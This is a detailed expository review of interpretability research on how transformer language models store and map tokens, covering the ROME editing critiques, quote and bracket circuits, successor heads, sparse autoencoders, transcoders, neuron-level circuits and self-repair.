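Niu and colleagues criticise ROME for a different reason. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". They argue that something that doesn't carry over to synonyms or to the reverse statement shouldn't be called knowledge.

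An associative memory would be expected to fail in both ways, because it maps keys to values and can't run backwards, and a synonym has a different key. Meng and colleagues had stated that the two directions need separate edits. The results therefore undermine the claim that ROME edits what a model knows, but they are compatible with a lookup in the MLP layers. Niu and colleagues accept that MLP weights store interpretable patterns, which they call patterns of token expression, and recommend studying the whole circuit, including attention.

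They also repeated causal tracing on grammatical agreement and no longer saw a clear split between early MLP layers and late attention layers. Many individual facts didn't show the split either, so the split is at best a tendency.

### Later evidence on where facts are stored

One weakness of the early work on knowledge neurons was that an edit could appear precise simply because it had little effect. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) therefore measured both how well each method suppressed the target knowledge and how much other knowledge survived. An earlier method left other knowledge almost intact but suppressed the target less effectively, which suggests that the neurons it selected had no strong link to any particular fact. Selecting neurons by differences in their activation worked better. The study used models that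 process images as well as text, so its results may not apply to names in ordinary language models.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models, but found that attention plays a greater role in Qwen-based models. This difference is unsurprising, since Nichani and colleagues showed that either kind of layer can hold facts. Qwen models would also be a good test of the argument about editing. If ROME worked just as well on their MLP layers, that would be further evidence that editing can insert a fact where the model didn't originally store it.

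## How are paired tokens such as opening and closing quotes matched?

Python accepts single or double quotation marks around a string, as long as both ends match. After `print("the train leaves at noon`, a model has to continue with `")`, but after `print('the train leaves at noon` it needs `')`. Both prompts end with the token "noon", so an MLP layer at that position gives the same output for both unless attention has brought in information about the opening mark, which could be hundreds of tokens back. MLP layers can therefore help at the opening mark, where they can prepare information for attention to carry, and at the end of the string, once attention has delivered it.

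### The quote circuit in a weight-sparse transformer

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) traces a complete solution to this task. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few entries of the residual stream (called channels in the paper), so a person can follow the connections by hand.

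The circuit has two steps. At the opening mark, two neurons in MLP0 convert the token's embedding into two signals. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both `("` and `('`. The other classifies the type of quote and is positive for `("` but negative for `('`. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the type signal from there, which favours `")` if positive and `')` if negative.

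In symbols, the head's output is

$$\sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q k_m}},$$

where $k_j$ is the detector signal at position $j$, $v_j$ is the type signal there, and $q$ is a positive number that is nearly the same for every prompt. Suppose $q = 1$, the detector is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, and the type signal is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one. The opening mark gets 94% of the attention, so the output is 0.94 or −0.94. With 99 other tokens it shrinks to 0.60 or −0.60, but the sign is still right. However, nothing in this circuit ignores a string that has already closed, so a line with two strings of different types would presumably require more machinery.

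The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so 32 of them are not used for this task. Gao and colleagues consider 41 few enough that one could perhaps find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

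In this circuit, MLP0 identifies the type of quote, the head moves that information, and later weights link the type to a closing token. No neuron maps `("` to `")`. The circuit depends on MLP0, even though MLP0's direct logit attribution for the closing token is zero at the opening mark. The models add bigram scores from a separate table to the logits at the end, so there is less need for their MLP layers to store likely next tokens than there is in GPT-2.

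### How pruning and ablation tested the circuit

To find each circuit, Gao and colleagues trained a mask that removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15. They replaced each removed node's activation with its mean over the training data, which tests whether the remaining nodes are sufficient. Ablating only the circuit and leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance. Averaged over 20 tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

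The researchers then spent about one person-day on each of three circuits, removing leftover nodes and patching individual ones to check their descriptions of the circuits. For the quote circuit, they also replaced the head's query with a constant on all of the training data. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they zeroed the output. Treating the query as constant is therefore a reasonable but inexact simplification.

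The researchers acknowledge that mean ablation is a fairly weak test. Resampling would be a stricter test, and they found it much harder to satisfy in early experiments. They also rescale and shift the pruned model's logits before measuring the loss, and are not sure that this is justified in general.

### Counting brackets by averaging

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with `]` or, if the list is nested, with `]]`. One attention head in layer 2 attends almost equally to every token, so it computes the share of the context that consists of opening brackets. The model uses this share as its measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 promotes `]]` if the share exceeds a fixed threshold.

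For example, one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate flat lists from nested ones. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed this on the unpruned model, which failed on long nested lists. They also made it close a flat list with `]]` by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. These correctly predicted errors are stronger evidence for the mechanism than good performance on the original task.

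The last MLP layer also takes part in this circuit, but its role seems minor, mainly amplifying a result that attention has already computed. Ablating the layer hurts performance unless one also strengthens the layer 4 head's signal, and a linear function can replace most of what the layer does to that signal. The circuit is less self-contained than the one for quotes. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified description, including 48 MLP neurons, add another 1,217.

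### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues offer evidence that these findings carry over to dense models. Dense models of similar ability also make errors on long nested lists, which suggests a shared mechanism, but a different mechanism could fail on long lists too. Sparse and dense models also do poorly at predicting the same tokens, and the overlap is about as large as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. This shows that the models behave similarly, but they could still use different circuits.

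The third is an intervention. They trained a four-layer sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between it and a four-layer dense model. The sparse model had a quote circuit much like the first one. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote, changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to that of a single quote, and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. So the dense model represents the quote type along a direction that its later layers use. But the sparse model was trained to match the dense one, and the test changed only one signal, so the result doesn't show that the dense model computes that signal with two neurons or moves it with one attention head.

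Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to explain frontier models completely, but they hope small sparse models will reveal patterns to look for in larger ones.

### Closing a bracket in an ordinary language model

A later study examined a dense model directly. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a method to split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. Each piece has one read direction and one write direction, like a neuron, but attention matrices have such pieces too. Given "< u , v", the model assigns ">" a probability of 0.547. They then ablated the pieces that seemed to matter, with these results (counting layers from zero):

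| Ablated pieces | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Layer 1 attention output | 0.015 |
| Layer 2 attention output | 0.020 |
| Layer 3 attention output, except one piece that affects the scale of activations | 0.498 |
| One piece of the layer 2 MLP | 0.243 |
| One piece of the layer 3 MLP | 0.158 |
| Both MLP pieces | 0.046 |

Attention in layers 1 and 2 carries the information about "<". The layers work partly in sequence, because the information layer 1 brings to the last position helps trigger layer 2's search for opening marks. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated both MLP pieces, the model shifted its probability to other closing marks, such as ")". It retained the information that something was open but not which kind of mark was needed. The late MLP layers therefore do more here than in the sparse circuits, helping turn the information from attention into a specific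 closing token. MLP0 also processes "<" before attention moves it, as in the quote circuit.

The circuit for this single prompt contains 158 pieces, even though the opening mark is only a few tokens back. Pruning under an easier test, which switches off everything outside the circuit, left only 14. That smaller circuit failed when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to partially ablate the other pieces. Under the easier test, layer 1 attention also seemed dispensable, but removing it from the real model nearly eliminates the prediction. Gao and colleagues pruned with the easier kind of test, so their models may use more than the 12 nodes to match quotes.

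### Heads and neurons that count parentheses

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran et al., 2025) compared attention heads with MLP neurons in seven models, from GPT-2 small to CodeLlama 7B. The models had to close nested parentheses, for example by producing `)))` after `print(str(str(123`. The tokenizers have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the models had to choose among four tokens. All seven models scored 100% when the answer was one or two parentheses, but every GPT-2 model scored 0% when it was four.

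A component's accuracy here is how often the right token scores highest of the four when the component's output is projected onto the vocabulary. One head in layer 30 of CodeLlama was almost always right for all four lengths, better than the full model's average of 96%. Of the model's 131,072 neurons, 852 were at least 70% accurate for one length, six for two lengths and none for more.

The input changes a neuron's activation but not its write vector, so only two tokens can gain the most from a single neuron, one when its activation is positive and the other when it is negative. For example, neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama has an average activation of −1.04 when the answer is `)` and 1.29 when the answer is `))))`, and it promotes the correct token in both cases. But in the second case it also promotes `)))`, so other components have to separate `)))` from `))))`.

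The comparison is somewhat unfair to MLP layers, because a head can write different vectors for different inputs and a neuron can't. A group of neurons or a whole layer would be a fairer counterpart to a head. Earlier MLP layers may also have prepared the information that the accurate head moves, since that head is in layer 30.

Rai and colleagues also amplified the most reliable components. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to nearly 100%, while amplifying 60 neurons had no effect on accuracy for three parentheses. This shows that the heads can produce the right answer, but not that the model normally depends on them. In Pythia 6.9B, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised accuracy on four parentheses to nearly 100%, so ablating one set might reveal little. All the prompts were synthetic and very similar.

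### Many ways to solve the same task

Models with different weights can match brackets equally well. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied this with bounded Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, up to a maximum depth. For example, "[()]" is valid but "([)]" isn't. The obvious method is to keep a list of open brackets and always close the latest one. A transformer could imitate this by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that seemed to do so.

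Wen and colleagues prove that this attention pattern isn't necessary. They consider a two-layer transformer whose first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth. Let $z_{\text{open}}$ and $z_{\text{close}}$ be what two matching brackets add to the second layer's attention output before normalisation. Under mild conditions, a model that predicts optimally at every length must satisfy

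$$z_{\text{open}} + z_{\text{close}} = 0.$$

A complete pair such as "()" doesn't affect which bracket must close next. Suppose each pair left a nonzero remainder $r$, and the rest of the text contributed $v$. After $n$ extra pairs, the total would be $v + nr$. Normalisation gives this vector a fixed length, so for large $n$ it would point nearly along $r$ whatever $v$ was, and the model could no longer determine which bracket is still open.

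Even a head that attends equally to every token can meet this condition. In "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" cancel, leaving only that of "[". Wen and colleagues prove that the condition can suffice with a construction in which the MLP after the attention layer works out which bracket is still open and predicts the next token. Because the MLP does the matching, the attention pattern contains no information about how brackets match. That MLP has six layers, more than in an ordinary transformer block, though they think a smaller one would probably work. Uniform attention works at any length here because the model normalises the attention output separately. The bracket-counting circuit lacks this step, so long lists dilute its signal.

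Training also produces this variety. Wen and colleagues trained small models from 40 random starting points and measured the squared distance between their attention patterns on one string of brackets. The average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns. All the models were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training, but they did much worse on strings about 16 times as long, so they hadn't learned the general rule. Penalising models whose matching brackets failed to cancel improved performance on the longer strings.

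A second theorem concerns any single matrix in a large enough transformer with random weights. By deleting weights from the transformer, one can almost always obtain two models that share an identical copy of that matrix but compute different functions. This is possible because unneeded layers can pass their input on almost unchanged. The theorem shows only that such models exist, not that training produces them, but it means that one can't tell what the whole network computes from a single matrix. The same caution applies to a neuron whose write vector promotes ")", because the neuron might only amplify a choice made earlier, as the " an" neuron in GPT-2 large may do. Wen and colleagues note that this isn't an argument against work on circuits, which examines components together.

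### Successor heads

In the quote circuit, the attention head moves a signal that MLP0 has prepared. Other heads do the mapping themselves. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe heads that map an item in a sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "1" to "2". A head multiplies what it attends to by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$. With $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$ and $U$ for the unembedding matrix, the head's direct contribution to the logits when it attends to $t$ is

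$$U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(e_t),$$

leaving aside normalisation. For "Monday", the head passes the test if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. Gould and colleagues call it a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, though GPT-2 large doesn't have one.

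One test of whether MLP0 could make the mapping alone applied the tuned lens to its output in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1.4B. The successor was the top prediction less than 1% of the time. The lens mostly gave bigram predictions, such as "morning" after "Sunday". Chang and Bergen showed that a tuned lens can produce bigrams even from raw embeddings, so these predictions don't prove that MLP0 computed the bigrams. But the low rate of successors suggests that the step from "Monday" to "Tuesday" happens later, in the attention head.

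MLP0's output contains an item's place in its sequence. Gould and colleagues trained a linear probe on numbers to predict the last digit, and it also gave the right position for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and number words. They then isolated a direction for each digit. Subtracting the direction for 5 from MLP0's output for "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the successor head in Pythia 1.4B promote "eighth". But the same kind of edit failed for days and letters, so these directions don't explain how the head gets from "Monday" to "Tuesday".

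The head also matters in ordinary text. In 64 numbered lists and similar passages, it always made a larger direct contribution to the next item's logit than any other head. This comparison excludes MLP layers and doesn't show that the model would fail without the head. On a random sample of web text and other documents, predicting successors accounted for 38% of the reduction in loss from the head's direct effect, but only about 6% of the reduction from its effects through later layers. For this mapping, the head seems to affect the logits mostly directly rather than through later MLP layers.

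## Is the single neuron the right unit to attribute and ablate?

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they take part in several unrelated mappings, and ablating one damages all of them. Suppose neuron A activates on "Poland" and "piano" and adds 2 to the logits of "Warsaw" and "keys", while neuron B activates on "Poland" and "door" and adds 2 to the logits of "Warsaw" and "handle". After "Poland", both neurons are active, so "Warsaw" gains 4 while "keys" and "handle" gain 2 each. The model gets the right answer even though neither neuron is specific to Poland and Warsaw. Ablating A leaves "Warsaw" tied with "handle" after "Poland", but it also weakens "keys" after "piano". Vocabulary projection doesn't isolate the mapping either, since A's top tokens include both "Warsaw" and "keys".

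One neuron in layer 21 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct may be a real example of this kind. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the model add pairs of numbers below 100. In 99.9% of random pairings of a sum ending in 1 with a sum ending in another digit, the neuron's attribution score was higher for the sum ending in 1. Yet an automatic description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it most, mentions the word "and" before lists. Either the neuron has both functions, or the description is poor.

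*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives the usual explanation, that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so can't give each concept its own neuron. If that is right, researchers need a different unit to attribute and ablate.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. For an activation vector $x$, such as an MLP layer's output, it computes

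$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. In the example with A and B, one feature could represent the combined output of the two neurons after "Poland".

An SAE describes what an MLP layer wrote but not how the layer computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that a feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing the feature back to the layer's input means tracing all of them. They instead use a transcoder, a wider MLP that predicts the layer's output from its input with few units active at a time. A transcoder feature has a read vector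 and a write vector, like a neuron, so one can look for its trigger and target tokens in the same way. But the transcoder is a separate network and could reproduce the layer's output by a different computation.

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

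### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features contribute to one another and to the prediction on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, introduces the procedure. Researchers run the model on the prompt and save its attention patterns. They then replace the MLP neurons with transcoder features and add error nodes for the exact difference between the transcoder's output and the real one, so the replacement gives the same prediction on this prompt. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its arrows show how much of the computation the features miss.

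With the attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed, everything between two features is linear. If features $i$ and $j$ are at the same position, and one leaves aside normalisation and routes through attention, the direct effect of $i$ on the input to $j$ is

$$a_i\,(w_i \cdot r_j),$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $w_i$ is what it writes before the layer of feature $j$, and $r_j$ is the read vector of feature $j$. This is direct logit attribution with a later feature's read vector in place of the unembedding vector. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool, computes the effect of every active feature, error node and input token on every other active feature and on the output logits. Researchers then remove the weak connections and group features with similar meanings by hand.

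The finished graph describes the replacement model, not the original, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a set of hypotheses. They test these by changing the activations of groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself and checking whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

One of their examples asks for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs suggest that the model represents the operation (opposite), the operand (small) and the language separately, and Lindsey and colleagues changed each in turn:

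| Part changed | Location of the features | Replacement | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last position | "Synonym" features | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Early layers, at the word "small" | Features for the heat of "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | First few layers, last position | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

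The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. If the model stored "small" to "large" and "petit" to "grand" as unrelated pairs, we would not expect features from English prompts to produce a French synonym. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports shared circuits across languages, though in its experiments, intervening on features in the final layers changed the output language.

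The operation was hard to change, as Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to about four times their activation on a real synonym prompt before the output switched, and they used six times for the reported results. Activations this strong put the model outside its normal range. The circuits also overlap only partly. Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three simplified graphs.

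The graph also doesn't show which component turns "small" into "large", the step that matters most for a token mapping. The antonym features seem to lead to "large" by changing where attention heads attend, and the method can't capture this effect because it holds attention patterns fixed. Attention heads could also do the mapping themselves. *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* describes heads, in models of various sizes and designs, whose weights map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south".

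Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and they write that even there the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### The greater-than task with transcoder features

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tests circuit tracing on a task whose mechanism is partly known, predicting the end year of a war. Hanna and colleagues had already traced this task to late MLP neurons in GPT-2 small. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 49,152 features per layer, 16 times the number of neurons. It reports a token accuracy of 59%, presumably the share of cases in which the replacement model and GPT-2 rank the same token first.

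Goodfire built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", picked the most influential features, and computed their direct logit attribution for every start year. Many of these features favoured late years, as the neurons had, but some depended much less on the start year than the neurons did. One feature in layer 8 promotes end years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it still promotes 62 for a war that started in 1790.

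Other features are much narrower than the neurons. One is active only for start years from 1706 to 1714 and promotes end years from about 10 to 30, and another is active only for 1711. These look more like entries in a lookup table than like a comparison of numbers. The transcoder's sparsity may be part of the reason, because a few narrow features per prompt are sparser than many broad ones. Goodfire also selected all its features on the 1711 prompt, which favours features specific to that year. Averaging over many prompts, as Hanna and colleagues did, might have given a cleaner circuit.

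Some features were unexpected. One promotes even end years after odd start years, and in ordinary text it activates on words such as the "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites. Another promotes low numbers for start years below 27, which works against the task.

For several features, the texts that activate them most don't match their logit attribution. The layer 8 feature activates just before the larger years in a text, even one in Roman numerals. This suggests that the feature is sensitive to earlier years, which its attribution barely shows. Goodfire suggests that attribution misses how features interact. Goodfire didn't ablate any of the features, so it is unclear which ones are necessary for the prediction.

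### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies put neurons at a disadvantage by comparing SAE features with the entries of the MLP layer's output vector. Each entry mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. The neurons' own activations are a more natural choice, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each type of unit, they ranked the units by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. They kept the top-ranked units as the circuit and mean-ablated the rest. They measured the circuit's faithfulness and also checked whether ablating the circuit instead removes the logit difference between the two verb forms.

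Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, which averages a unit's gradient over several steps between the two sentences. The remaining gap closed with a method called RelP, which scores a unit $v$ by

$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

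Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two sentences and $m$ is the logit difference. To reduce noise, the gradient is computed with the attention patterns, normalisation scales and gate nonlinearities fixed at their values for this input. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, and results for two Gemma 2 models were similar. The comparison slightly favours SAEs, because an SAE circuit could include as a unit the error term, which contains everything the SAE fails to reconstruct.

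A small circuit can still consist of neurons with mixed roles. One of the most important neurons at the last noun in these sentences activates positively at the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural forms in other languages. The task is also easy for neurons because it only requires choosing between two verb forms in very similar sentences. Recalling thousands of facts could require far more overlap between neurons.

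### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied a factual task that Lindsey and colleagues had analyzed with transcoder features. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In its attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". There is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

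In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the neuron method selected 257 neurons for the same question, excluding 12 that appeared on every task. Arora and colleagues chose 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the top prediction, mostly in line with the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for instance, the model named capitals of other states.

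The match between the groups is weaker evidence than the interventions, because the researchers knew which groups to look for and left out more than 90% of the circuit. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

A single neuron in layer 23 responds to "is" in statements about state capitals. On 50 questions about different cities, scaling its activation by factors from 0 to 2 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is the reverse of the switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw" in GPT-2 Medium. The neuron's write vector is the same for every state, so the neuron can't by itself determine which capital the model names. It behaves like part of a shared offset for "capital of".

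### Do features score better than neurons?

If neurons are too mixed to interpret, features should do clearly better on standard tests. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2025, compared them on SAEBench, a set of eight measures. One of these, absorption, measures how far a simple concept, such as words that start with "S", is split over several units. Sparse probing measures how well a few units predict properties of new text. These are results for one middle layer of each model:

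| | SAE features | Original neurons | Neurons of a random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption, Gemma 2 2B (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Absorption, Llama 3.1 8B (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Sparse probing, Gemma 2 2B | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.798 |
| Sparse probing, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.837 |

The neurons do better than the SAE features on absorption and almost as well on probing. People inspecting the units by hand also found concepts about equally often in both. But a model with random weights scores nearly as well as the trained models. We therefore can't tell from these two measures which unit the model uses, and a tie on them is only weak support for neurons.

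### Splitting a neuron's weights

A neuron can also be split into smaller units. ROTATE (Avrahamy et al.) breaks a neuron's weight vector into directions that each favour a few tokens, using only the weights and the unembedding matrix, with no text needed.

It relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much a distribution is dominated by extreme values:

$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \frac{\text{mean of } (z_t - \mu)^4}{\sigma^4},$$

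where $z_t$ is the score of token $t$ in the vocabulary projection, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, a vector that gives one token a score of 1 and all others 0 has a kurtosis of about 98. If it gives two tokens a score of 1, the kurtosis falls to about 48, and for scores that follow a normal distribution it is 3. Maximising kurtosis thus favours vectors that promote few tokens. As evidence that this tracks single concepts, Avrahamy and colleagues looked at the single-concept neurons that Hong and others had found in Llama 2 7B. The median one had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

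For a weight vector $w$, ROTATE searches for a rotated copy $v$ that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v),$$

where $z$ is the vocabulary projection of $v$. The cosine term keeps $v$ close to $w$, since otherwise the search could return a direction unrelated to the neuron. The method then masks the tokens that $v$ favours most and searches again, 50 times per vector.

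To test the directions, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A direction counts as faithful if the fitting texts activate the neuron significantly more. The comparison uses the SAE features that best match the neuron's weights:

| Share of faithful directions | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 |
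|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SAE features (two ways of describing them) | 0.45–0.49 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE does better than the SAEs in every layer, though more than half its directions fail the test in Gemma. The SAEs were at a disadvantage because they were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to describe single neurons.

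Avrahamy and colleagues also ablated single directions. If $v$ has length 1, subtracting $(w \cdot v)\,v$ from a neuron's weight vector $w$ removes that direction and leaves the rest of the neuron unchanged. When they did this to the gate vector, the neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts that matched the direction and hardly changed on others. This result partly follows from the setup, because they had matched each text to the direction it aligned with most.

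Write vectors were tested by inserting the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, then counting how many of the generated tokens were among a direction's top 50. Removing that direction from the vector cut the frequency of those tokens by 87–90%, while removing a different direction raised it by 14–24% on average, with wide variation. A group of tokens can therefore be deleted from a write vector fairly cleanly, but the test did not measure how much this changes the model's predictions in ordinary text.

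Different texts activate different read directions of a neuron, but an active neuron writes all its directions at once. In the opening example, one could remove neuron A's response to "Poland" without changing its response to "piano", but removing "keys" from its write vector would affect every input that activates the neuron.

### Conclusions that depend on the unit

An MLP layer's output is the same vector whether we divide it into neurons, features or ROTATE's directions. Results from replacing the whole output, such as the transplant from Poland to China, therefore don't depend on the choice of unit, although claims about how the layer produces that output might.

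The step from Dallas to Texas is well supported. It appears in transcoder features and in neurons, in models from different companies, and interventions on both features and neurons support it. The main known bias of cross-layer transcoders would hide this step rather than create it. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a short research project, found in a small artificial model that these transcoders can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, and that common sparsity penalties encourage this. The project also found early signs that single-layer and cross-layer transcoders can suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models, so a graph without intermediate steps is poor evidence that the model uses none.

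For the greater-than task, analyses of neurons and of features both support the conclusion that several components together favour later years. The choice of unit determines whether each component makes a broad comparison or covers a few start years, so the narrow features aren't good evidence that GPT-2 small stores a table of years.

Claims that a mapping has, or lacks, its own unit are the least secure. The October 2025 study found that most transcoder features have no close counterpart among the original neurons. So finding a feature that maps "Poland" to "Warsaw" wouldn't mean that the model has a neuron that does the same. The absence of such a neuron also doesn't rule out that several neurons consistently produce the mapping together.

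The antonym task shows the same problem. Arora and colleagues traced it through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using six words in nine languages. They found hundreds of neurons that track the language and tens that track the word or its attribute, such as temperature, so neurons represent operand and language separately, as features do in Claude. But they found no neuron that represents "opposite" across all the prompts, and none that controls the output language alone. The lack of an "opposite" neuron may not be due to studying neurons instead of features, because the operation in Claude also involved a group of features, and the two studies examined different models. Tracing the same prompts in Llama with transcoder features would help to settle this.

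## Why do attribution and ablation give different answers?

Ablation lets later components respond, whereas direct logit attribution doesn't. In the Warsaw example, neuron 1's attribution for "Warsaw" minus "Poland" was 3.0 / 2 = 1.5. Suppose a neuron in a later layer reads neuron 1's output and pushes the other way, contributing −0.8. If we zero neuron 1 and hold the scale fixed, the later neuron has less to oppose, and its contribution changes to −0.2. The logit difference then falls by

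$$1.5 - (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.9.$$

Both numbers are correct. The direct effect is 1.5, and the total effect is 0.9 because neuron 1's output also causes 0.6 of opposition. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.9 - (-1.5) = 0.6.$$

The later neuron in this example computes the same function of its input in both runs, so the model isn't detecting damage and fixing it, even though the name suggests that it is. Researchers disagree about how often real models work this way and how often they have genuine backups.

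### Layers that compensate in Chinchilla

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays. For every attention and MLP layer, they computed the attribution for the model's top token at the last position. They then replaced the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts and measured how much the same token's logit fell.

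For most prompts and layers, ablation had a smaller effect than attribution predicted. This was unexpected, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also remove information that later layers use. The two measures were also only weakly correlated, except in the late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared the attributions of later layers before and after each ablation, and saw two kinds of response. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token than usual, which they call the Hydra effect. The other response came from late MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit, which lowered it less after the ablation. The two responses were strongest in the middle of the model, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23, nearly all of the compensation came from the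 MLP layers.

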